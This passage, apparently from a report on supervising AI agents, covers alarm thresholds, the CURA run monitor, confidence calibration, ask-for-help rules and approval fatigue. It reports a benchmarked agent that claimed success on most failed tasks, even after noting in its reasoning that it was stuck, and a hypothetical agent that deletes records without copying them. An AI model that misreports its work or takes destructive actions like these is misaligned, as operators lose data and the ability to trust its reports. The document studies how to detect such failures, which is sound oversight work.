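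Some professionals keep answering unreliable alarms, perhaps because the alarms are easy to check. At five air traffic control facilities, 47 percent of conflict alerts were false, but the facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered ones. A controller can usually judge an alert by looking at the radar screen already in front of them.

### False alarms and misses do different damage

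An operator complies with an alarm by acting when it sounds, and relies on it by leaving the process alone while it is silent. Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, proposed that false alarms weaken compliance and misses weaken reliance. If each error had only that effect, a designer could choose which one to tolerate by deciding whether compliance or reliance mattered more.

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested the idea with pilots who flew a simulated drone while an auditory alert helped them monitor its gauges. Misses affected only reliance, as Meyer had predicted, but false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance. The alert made only two or three errors of each kind, too few for a firm conclusion. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues added eye tracking to a similar simulation in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Frequent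 false alarms drew the pilots' eyes toward the gauges and away from their other tasks, an effect Meyer had predicted for misses.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a version in which the alarms made many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while they watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and they had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups' alarms were right in 60 percent of trials but made opposite kinds of mistake.

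| Alarm | Errors in 80 trials | Students' sensitivity to faults (d′) | Average time to report a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

Students with the false-alarm-prone device did worse than students with no alarm at all. They took 1.69 seconds to respond even to correct alarms, apparently because they reread the gauge first. Students with the miss-prone device responded to its rare alarms in 0.37 seconds. False alarms also hurt performance on the joystick task in trials where no alarm sounded, so students with the false-alarm-prone device seem to have kept checking the gauge instead of relying on the alarm.

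The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only eight students, and Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. Their students almost always trusted green lights, whether the red ones were correct 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is much stronger. Still, if Dixon and colleagues are right, an operator whose agent raises too many false alarms may ignore its warnings and watch its runs anyway.

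An alarm can also draw attention to the wrong place. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested professional airport screeners with software that drew a red frame around possible explosives in X-ray images. Sometimes the frame marked something harmless in a bag that had a knife elsewhere. Screeners who got these misplaced alarms missed about 8 percentage points more knives than screeners whose false alarms fell only on harmless bags. Similarly, an operator who follows an alarm to step 31 of an agent's run and finds nothing wrong there could overlook the mistake at step 12.

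### Graded alarms

In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed that an alarm should show how likely trouble is, instead of only sounding or staying silent. The simplest version adds a yellow warning for trouble that is less likely than the red alarm indicates. Operators can then give the red alarm their full attention and still see the weaker evidence.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested the idea on 44 students in the same simulated plant in 2014. The students had no way to check an alert. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty. All three systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers but divided them differently.

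| System | Light | Share true | Students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two kinds | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three kinds | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |

Both graded systems reduced needless repairs, and the one with three kinds of alert led to the fewest wrong decisions overall. Neither system reduced the number of faulty containers that students let through. With three kinds of alert, about six of the 30 faults got a yellow light, and the students treated yellow almost exactly like green.

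Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that their students had used the most detailed system as an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Researchers in their laboratory later tested such an alarm. On its own, this alarm missed more faults than any of the other systems, but the people using it acted on almost every alarm, and users and alarm together missed the fewest. So a designer who lowers the threshold to be safe can end up with more missed faults. However, nearly a third of the containers in that test were faulty and nobody could check an alarm, so the result may not apply to operators who can look at the agent's work.

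### What an agent reports about its own failures

The simplest way to alert an operator would be for the agent to report its own failures. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works before building an alternative. They ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software such as browsers and spreadsheets. The agent used three instances of one language model, qwen3.7-plus. The first judged whether the task was possible, the second wrote a plan, and the third carried out the plan.

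The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. In 64 of the 71 failures, it reported success, and 61 of those reports mentioned no obstacle. Six of the other failed runs hit the 100-step limit, and a content filter stopped the seventh. The agent had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

The agent often admitted in its written reasoning what it left out of its report. In one browser task, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", then declared the task done and scored zero. Reports of success also became less reliable as runs grew longer. Of those made within ten steps, 88 percent were correct, compared with 41 percent of those made after 50 steps.

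Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, and the agent's instructions partly explain why it didn't report its failures. They limited the failure tool to unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question the earlier judgment that a task was possible. Seven impossible tasks had been wrongly judged possible. In four of them, the agent correctly worked out that the task was impossible but deferred to the earlier judgment. A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks, though more than half of its claims of success were false. The stronger agent might have admitted more failures under different instructions, but an operator relying on its reports would not have learned of any of the 71 failures.

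### How CURA turns weak signs into an alarm

CURA is a separate program that reads the agent's screenshots, actions and written reasoning without changing how the agent works. It makes no calls to a language model of its own. After each step it updates six measurements:

- how much text the agent is producing, as a measure of effort;
- how many of the last ten steps came with phrases such as "not working", "try again" or "going in circles";
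- how far the step departs from a normal step of its type in duration, amount of text, length of reasoning and change on the screen;
- how much the new screen differs from what a simple model, trained on successful runs, predicted;
- how the agent's visits are spread over the screens it has seen;
- how new the current screen is, with a lack of new screens counting as a bad sign.

Each of these six signals is weak evidence by itself. A successful run can contain a long step or a failed first attempt, and 45 percent of the successful runs contained at least one of the telltale phrases. CURA therefore combines the signals. To put them on a common scale, it subtracts each signal's average for successful runs and divides by its usual spread. It then adds them up to get S_t, the suspicion score for step t, which is near zero for an ordinary step and positive for a suspicious one.

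CURA accumulates these scores with a rule that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − k), starting from W_0 = 0

W is the running total and k is a small allowance, which CURA sets at 0.5. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. Subtracting k lowers the total during normal work, so the effect of a single odd step fades. W can't fall below zero, so a long stretch of good work doesn't delay a later alarm.

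Here is how the rule would handle an invented run that goes wrong at step 4, with a threshold of 16.97, one of several from Kumar and colleagues.

| Step | S_t | S_t − 0.5 | W_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 11.7 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 14.0 |
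| 10 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 17.6: alarm |

No single step comes near the threshold, and step 6 looks normal, but the alarm still sounds six steps after the trouble starts. It accumulates small signs, much as the first officer Norman imagined did. This partly addresses Norman's complaint about instruments that buzz at one fixed level.

The threshold determines how many good runs the alarm will interrupt, and CURA sets it from successful runs alone. Kumar and colleagues split these runs into two groups, using one to learn what normal steps look like and the other for calibration. They start with a threshold so high that hardly any calibration run would reach it, then lower it in stages. At each stage, they use a statistical test to check whether the results rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a false alarm rate above the chosen limit, say 10 percent. They stop at the first stage that fails the test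 and keep the last threshold that passed.

The test leaves a safety margin. With 100 calibration runs and a 10 percent limit on the false alarm rate, it allows at most four false alarms, because a true rate of 10 percent would produce five or fewer slightly more than one time in 20. The method needs no examples of failure, which are scarce when an agent is good, but it does not guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch.

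### What CURA caught and missed

With the limit at 10 percent, CURA flagged 30 of the 71 failures (42.3 percent) and 19 of the 290 successes (6.6 percent). In the failures it caught, the alarm came a median of 31 steps before the run ended. When Kumar and colleagues repeatedly re-split the data and tested on successful runs not used for calibration, CURA flagged about 41 percent of failures and 5.6 percent of successes.

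| Limit on false alarms | Threshold | Successes flagged | Failures flagged | Median steps before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

The median in the last column falls at a lower threshold because that threshold also catches shorter failures, which have fewer steps left. Each alarm still sounds at least as early as before, and in the invented run it would have sounded at step 7 instead of step 10. The column also doesn't show how long an operator has to prevent permanent harm, because it counts steps to the end of the task. The harm may have become permanent long before then, and the benchmark doesn't record when it did.

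Much of CURA's information comes from how long agents work, since failing agents work longer. When Kumar and colleagues ranked finished runs by risk, CURA's combined score put a random failure above a random success 82.8 percent of the time. Ranking by the total amount of text alone did so 80.2 percent of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. CURA generally did better than simpler alarms while runs were still in progress. At the 10 percent limit, it caught 41 percent of failures, compared with 34 percent for an alarm based on text alone and 34 percent for one that went off at step 40. At the 20 percent limit, the figures were 56, 38 and 47 percent. At 5 percent, the text-only alarm was slightly ahead. A team could therefore get much of the benefit from a step counter, which is easy to build.

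The alarms also helped another AI model rescue failing runs. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with the 20 percent threshold. When the alarm sounded, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, looked at the task, the plan, the recent steps and the screen, then sent a short correction or ordered a new plan. It stepped in on 38 runs, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. The same number succeeded when the stronger model wrote the plan for every task from the start, but that required using it in all 70 runs. Some of these tasks would have succeeded on a second try anyway, and Kumar and colleagues advise reading the result as a tie between the two methods, not as a measure of how many failures either one can fix. A human operator would also need time to understand the situation, which the experiment did not test.

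Interrupting good runs can also do harm. The same threshold flagged 46 of the 290 successes, and when Kumar and colleagues reran those under the same arrangement, eight failed. Two of the eight had no intervention, so chance explains some of the failures. Stopping flagged runs outright would be much worse. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, it would have cut the share of solved tasks from 80.3 to 72.3 percent, because some runs that look bad recover when the agent corrects its own errors.

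CURA works best on failures that drag on. It flagged 17 of the 28 failures in tasks that used several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in word processing and media playback. In the failures it missed, the agent typically finished quickly, repeated little and confidently reported success. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split. Some failures were stalls, in which the agent loops or repeats useless actions. With two small models, failed runs had 2.5 and 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones. Other failures were silent drift, in which each action looks sensible but the agent is no longer doing what the user wanted.

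In one of the document tasks, the agent wrote a plan based on wrong assumptions about style and carried it out correctly, scoring 0.29 out of 1. When Kumar and colleagues supplied the right content, the same agent scored 0.99, and nothing in its behavior distinguished the two runs. CURA would probably fail to flag the archive agent for the same reason. The agent deletes 26 batches without hesitation, and its steps look like those of an agent doing the job properly.

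Wei and colleagues handle drift with a second monitor, which detects when the agent has reached a milestone. A stronger model then compares the screen and the recent steps with the original instruction. This takes far less computation than checking every step, and it doesn't depend on the agent showing signs of trouble. In the archive run, a check after the first batch could reveal an empty archive, provided the checking model interpreted "archive" as the operator did.

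### How the base rate changes the alarm

CURA's alarms look fairly trustworthy on the benchmark. It raised 49, of which 30 were real, or 61 percent. But the agent failed about one task in five, and few people would let an agent that bad work unattended. The share of true alarms depends on the failure rate:

share true = (r × h) ÷ (r × h + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of runs that fail, h is the share of failures that the alarm catches and f is the share of good runs that it wrongly flags. Keeping CURA's rates for h and f, the numbers for 1,000 runs are as follows.

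| Runs that fail | Failures flagged | Good runs flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 (as on the benchmark) | 83 | 53 | 61% |
| 10 (one in 100) | 4 | 65 | 6% |
| 1 (one in 1,000) | 0.4 | 65 | 0.6% |

The monitor is the same in each of these rows. When the agent fails less often, each of the monitor's alarms is less likely to be true. If the agent fails one time in 100, the alarms are true less often than in the worst group that Manzey and colleagues tested. A team that installs a monitor and then improves its agent could find that the monitor becomes a nuisance.

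Raising the threshold has limited benefit. At CURA's strictest setting, about 11 percent of alarms would be true if one run in 100 failed, and the monitor would catch only 28 percent of failures. To make half the alarms true while catching as many failures as it does with a 6.6 percent false alarm rate, the monitor would have to lower that rate to about 0.4 percent. Proving that a threshold achieves this with CURA's level of confidence would take roughly 700 successful runs with no false alarms. A large company has that many runs, but a small team with a new agent may not.

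### Consequences for design

Alarms can still be worth having when only 6 percent of them indicate real failures. They narrow 1,000 runs down to 69, and the operator has to check about 16 alarms for each real failure. If a check takes 30 seconds, the operator spends about eight minutes per failure found, which is little time for a lost customer database but a lot for a badly formatted slide. If a check means rereading the whole run, most operators will give up on the alarms, with some justification.

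The experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that making alerts easy to check does more to keep people responding than modestly improving their accuracy. An alert should therefore come with the evidence needed to confirm or dismiss it. An operator who sees "Unusual behavior detected" has to investigate, but can check "3,500 records removed, 0 in the archive" against their request in a few seconds. CURA can't produce the second message because it detects that a run looks wrong, but not why. When Kumar and colleagues tried to predict from behavior whether a better plan would fix a failure, they did little better than chance. The designer would have to display the results so far alongside the alarm, or have another model write the explanation. A confident but mistaken explanation could mislead the operator, as the misplaced frames misled the airport screeners.

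A monitor could add mildly suspicious runs to a list that the operator reviews at the end of the day, and interrupt only when the evidence is strong or the agent is about to take an irreversible step. Operators may ignore the list, as the students ignored yellow lights, so it suits only errors that can wait or that someone can still undo. A low threshold for interrupting makes sense before the archive agent empties the recycle bin, because a false alarm causes only a short delay, while a missed error would mean losing 13,000 records.

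Where a pause is safe, the agent should wait while the operator checks. This keeps the lead time from running out and avoids the losses of ending every suspicious run. Automatic classifiers can instead block an action without interrupting the operator, but this leaves out the operator's judgment.

Thresholds also go out of date. When Kumar and colleagues applied their monitor to the same agent with a stronger planning model, the false alarm rate tripled. A team that changes the model, the instructions or the kind of work should recalibrate the threshold on new successful runs before relying on the alarm again.

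Operators also need to know that the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a run succeeded. On the benchmark, 41 of the 312 runs that triggered no alarm at the 10 percent limit had failed. That is 13 percent, compared with 20 percent of all runs. An interface that puts a green tick beside every run without an alarm would encourage operators to skip the fast, confident failures that the monitor can't detect.

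## The case for agents that state doubt and ask for help

A monitor such as CURA evaluates a run from the outside, where a guess can look exactly like a sound decision. An agent that misreads an instruction may send the same commands, at the same speed, as one that follows a clear instruction. Before sending them, the first agent may have chosen between two readings of the instruction, assumed the contents of a file it couldn't open, or picked one of two similar account names because the task required a name. Displays usually show the agent's choice, and monitors track the steps that follow from it. Only the agent has information about the alternatives it passed over, so the argument is that it should tell the operator when it is unsure, blocked or guessing.

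Suppose the archive agent reads its instruction and estimates a 50 percent chance that "archive" means "delete" and a 40 percent chance that it means "copy, then delete." It acts on the more likely reading, and nothing on the screen shows how close the decision was. A question at step 1 would have settled the meaning before the agent wrote the faulty script at step 12. A stated doubt can therefore alert operators before an error begins, which is earlier than any alarm that responds to the error itself.

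Stating doubt and asking for help only works if the agent has doubts. An agent that never considers copying the records won't ask about it. An agent can also have doubts and leave them out of its report, like the one that wrote about "going in circles" and then declared success. How often current agents recognize trouble and admit it is a separate question, which would hardly be worth studying if operators ignored an agent that told them how sure it was.

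### What people do when a machine shows its confidence

In one study, pilots handled icing better when an automated aid showed how confident it was. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

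That last result matters most for supervision. An overall reliability figure is the same on every approach, so the pilot can't use it to decide which diagnosis to doubt. A confidence display varies from case to case. People seem to watch a machine better when its performance visibly varies, as participants with the variable system did in the engine gauge experiment.

Helldin and colleagues tested a similar display on drivers in 2013. Seven bars in the instrument panel showed how uncertain a self-driving system was. According to Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues in *Automation Transparency*, drivers with the bars could look away from the road and do other tasks for longer than drivers without them, but still took over the driving faster.

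Kunze and colleagues got a more mixed result in their own simulator study of 34 drivers. The car drove itself through fog of varying thickness while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet. One group saw a stylized heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell, and the screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose. The car handed over control once, seven seconds before a collision. Drivers with the heartbeat took over more safely and had a better grasp of the situation beforehand, but they reported a higher workload and did worse on the search task. If each agent had a display like this, an operator with four agents would have to keep checking four of them.

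The heartbeat was also certain to be accurate, because the software calculated it directly from the visibility. Drivers could see the fog, but an operator can't see what makes an agent unsure about the word "archive". These experiments are good evidence about how people use accurate confidence information, but an agent built on a language model may not provide it.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) is closer to the language model case. In this experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems...").

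| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges were in the same direction but too small to be statistically significant. People who saw first-person hedges still did much worse on questions the AI answered incorrectly than people who had no AI, and they also became less willing to use the system.

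The hedges in the experiment appeared at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether that answer was wrong. The improvement must have come from people growing more careful in general, which helps when the AI is wrong half the time. With an agent that is right 99 times in 100, random hedges would mostly lead operators to check correct answers. Hedges would help there only if they appeared mostly on wrong answers.

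### Whether the number means anything

A stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that 80 percent of the runs marked "80 percent" succeed. To check this, a team groups past runs by stated confidence and counts the successes in each group. Here are invented figures for 1,000 runs.

| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% |
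| 80% | 250 | 175 | 70% |
| 60% | 150 | 90 | 60% |

This agent's overconfidence does the most damage in the 600 runs marked 95 percent, because operators will probably skip those runs, and 90 of them failed. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between stated confidence and actual success rate, weighting each gap by its number of runs. Here it is (600 × 10 + 250 × 10 + 150 × 0) ÷ 1,000, or 8.5 percentage points.

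To be useful, stated confidence must be higher for successful runs than for failed ones, as well as having a low calibration error. Altogether 775 of the runs succeeded, so an agent that stated 77.5 percent every time would have no calibration error, but its operator couldn't tell which runs to check.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be calibrated at every step of a long run and still reveal little about whether the whole run will succeed. Suppose an agent states 95 percent confidence at each of 20 steps and is right 95 percent of the time at each. If its errors are independent, only about 36 percent of runs are free of errors, but if all the errors fall in the same few runs, 95 percent are.

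Lin and colleagues also tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, which casts some doubt on the claim that agents have special information about how much difficulty they are having. Pooling early and late steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. For example, an agent that always states 80 percent confidence, but is right 90 percent of the time early on and 70 percent later, looks perfectly calibrated on average.

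Training can improve calibration with few human labels, at least for single questions. In *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) first trained models on how consistently they answered the same question, which requires no human labels. The researchers then needed only 1,000 answers marked right or wrong, about 0.18 percent of the full set, to get close to the best achievable result. Labels for agent runs would take more work, because someone has to work out whether each run succeeded.

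### A rule for when to ask

An agent can also use its confidence to decide when to ask for help, even if that confidence isn't calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this called KnowNo. In one example, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The robot's language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability, and the software keeps every option above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose.

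The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases in which someone has marked the right option:

1. For each of N past cases, take f, the probability the model gave to the right option, and calculate the score 1 − f.
2. Choose ε, the share of failures the user will tolerate.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and call the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, q.
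4. In a new case, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose a team has 19 past requests to the archive agent and will tolerate failures in 10 percent of new ones. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-highest of the 19 scores. That score comes from the request where the model gave the right reading the second-lowest probability of the 19. If the two lowest probabilities were 0.08 and 0.22, the threshold is 0.22. Here is what the agent does with three new requests, all from operators who want the records copied and then deleted.

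| Request | Copy, then delete | Delete only | Mark as inactive | Options kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Archive the old records" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2 | Asks |
| "Move the old records to the archive database" | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | Goes ahead, correctly |
| "Archive and clear out the old records" | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 1 | Deletes without copying |

The method allows for failures like the third. If the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to hold any rank when all 20 requests are ordered by the probability of the right reading. The threshold excludes the right reading only when the new request ranks in the bottom two, which happens 2 times in 20.

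If the team tolerates only 5 percent, q becomes the highest score and the threshold falls to 0.08. The agent would then ask about the third request too, because copying, at 0.12, stays among the options. It would still carry out the second request without asking. With 19 past cases, the team can't set a target above 95 percent, and a target of 99 percent requires at least 99 cases.

Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and tightened the threshold slightly, so that the guarantee would hold for about 99 in 100 of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they scored each past run by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. That makes the guarantee cover the whole run and avoids the problem with step-by-step confidence.

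The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same mix as past ones, the person chooses correctly when asked, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. The rule doesn't prevent physical failures, such as the gripper dropping a bowl. In a kitchen test with a target of 85 percent, the robot chose the right plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of the tasks.

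An accuracy target also applies only to the average across all requests. An agent could meet a 95 percent target and still misread every request that involves deletion, if such requests make up less than one in 20.

The robots also asked for help often. When one of them sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, it completed 74 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent without help, but it asked for help in 58 percent of steps and 92 percent of trials. In the kitchen, the robot asked 67 percent of the time, and the rate rose to 86 percent when Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which had a bias toward certain answer letters. The rule makes up for a poor model by having the robot ask more often, which leaves the operator with more questions to answer.

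### From asking about plans to holding back actions

By 2026 researchers had adapted the rule to agents that operate phones. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA* (a different system from CURA), train a separate model to score how risky each proposed tap or keystroke is. The user sets a harm budget, α, and the agent carries out actions that score at or below a threshold. Another model reviews the rest and recommends that the agent abort, think again or ask the user to confirm. Sending some doubtful actions back to the agent reduces how often it has to ask the user.

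The threshold is the highest one at which

(harmful past actions at or below the threshold + 1) ÷ (past actions + 1) ≤ α

With 999 past actions and a budget of 1 percent, up to nine harmful actions may fall at or below the threshold. If 30 of the 999 were harmful, CORA has to hold back at least 21 of them. If only six were harmful, even the highest threshold meets the condition, so CORA holds back nothing. A user whose agent rarely does harm therefore needs a much smaller budget, which requires more data. At 0.1 percent, the calibration set needs at least 999 actions, and with only 999, none of the harmful ones may get through.

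Feng and colleagues say a 1 percent budget means that, on average, no more than 1 percent of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula is a little weaker, because it counts harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes. If CORA holds back half of those, up to 2 percent of the actions it lets through could be harmful.

The guarantee again assumes that new actions resemble past ones, which is doubtful on phones, where apps and layouts keep changing. CORA can give more weight to past actions from the apps that a user opens most, but that helps only with apps already in the data. On two existing benchmarks and a new set of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks, Feng and colleagues found that CORA balanced safety, helpfulness and interruptions better than the alternatives. It does so by relying on an outside judge instead of the agent's own account of its doubt, so it could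 miss a misreading that the agent and the judge both make.

### What an operator can do with a stated doubt

How an agent words its doubt determines what the operator can do about it, and also what happens if the operator is looking elsewhere.

| Form | What the archive agent might write | What the operator can do | If nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Confidence: 50%" | Check the least certain runs first | The run continues |
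| Hedge | "I think this will archive the records" | Be more careful in general | The run continues |
| Named doubt | "Not sure whether to copy the records first. Going ahead without copying." | Check that one decision | The run continues |
| Question | "Should I copy the records before deleting them?" | Settle it in a word | The run waits |
| Refusal | "Stopped before deleting anything, because I can't find a copy of these records." | Find the cause, then change the task or take over | The job stays undone |

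If an agent states its confidence as a percentage, software can sort runs by it or pause those below a limit. How people respond to a verbal hedge depends heavily on the exact words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after various openings. The rate was 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". But it was 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure it's", although many writers would use the two interchangeably. It was also 68 percent for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence. So an operator could trust one answer more than another only because the agent happened to phrase it differently.

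A specific doubt gives the operator something to check, unlike a percentage or a hedge. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that the likelihood of failure matters less than whether stepping in now would change the outcome. An agent may be only 50 percent confident because a website keeps going down, which the operator can't fix. Another may be 90 percent confident but have one doubt that the operator could resolve immediately. The second agent should speak up, but a rule based on percentages alone would pick the first.

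Questions and refusals also halt the job and give the operator time to act, as a plan preview does when the agent waits for approval. A specific doubt recorded in a log comes too late for the archive job if nobody opens the log for two minutes. Refusal makes sense when a short answer can't remove the problem, or when the operator needs to take over. When the agent refuses, it should list what it has already done, since a half-finished job can be worse than one that never started.

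### What questions cost

Each question takes the operator's time, so an agent should ask only when

chance that its guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the operator's time, including the time to get back to other work. If a wrong guess would take an hour to undo, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above about 3 percent. If a wrong guess would delete records that take 200 hours to rebuild, it should ask whenever that chance is above 1 in 6,000. It should never ask about the wording of a heading that someone can change in a minute. KnowNo treats every wrong option alike, so it would ask about the heading as readily as about the deletion.

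Agents in everyday use already ask for clarification fairly often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code and found that the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted about 5 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users about 9 percent.

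Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for the stops. The most common, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 percent were to get approval before acting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32 percent. In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked first. Anthropic cautions that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and the counts don't show whether it does.

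Even a useful question may make users check the answer less carefully, without designers noticing. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone got one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the result, compared with 81 for the others, and accepted 52 percent of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 percent. They felt better understood and more satisfied. They also accepted more of the correct answers, 76 percent compared with 61, so the questions made them less critical of correct and faulty answers alike.

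People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60 percent of the assistant's answers when the error was in a part of the task that a question had covered, compared with 43 percent when the error was elsewhere. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, respect that choice, and then propose a two-week delivery when the person had asked for installation within one week. Zheng and colleagues studied consumer decisions, and operators of agents may behave differently. But an operator who has just told the archive agent to copy the records first might well be less likely to notice that it is copying them to "archive_test". When an agent acts on an answer, it could show the result next to the operator's original requirements, to give the operator a reason to reread them.

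## The case for automatic checks in place of human attention

Questions, plan previews and alarms all require a person to read something and decide. Coding agents have relied mainly on permission prompts, which, like plan previews, pause the agent while the operator decides. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts, and concludes that software should do the checking instead.

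In mid-August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode a classifier, itself a language model, reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. By mid-November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Approval fatigue

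Most commands are safe, so an operator who read every prompt carefully might also approve 97 percent of them. The steps people take to avoid the prompts are better evidence than the approval rate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether. About 43 percent of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let the agent run any program in Python or a similar language. That is close to allowing everything, since a Python program can also delete files.

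In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), fewer than half of the 107 software practitioners surveyed said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. Care in reviewing code doesn't seem to carry over to approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't, even after the study adjusted for how much they used agents.

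Operators miss problems partly because approval prompts give them too little information. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 problem reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files.

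### People against the classifier

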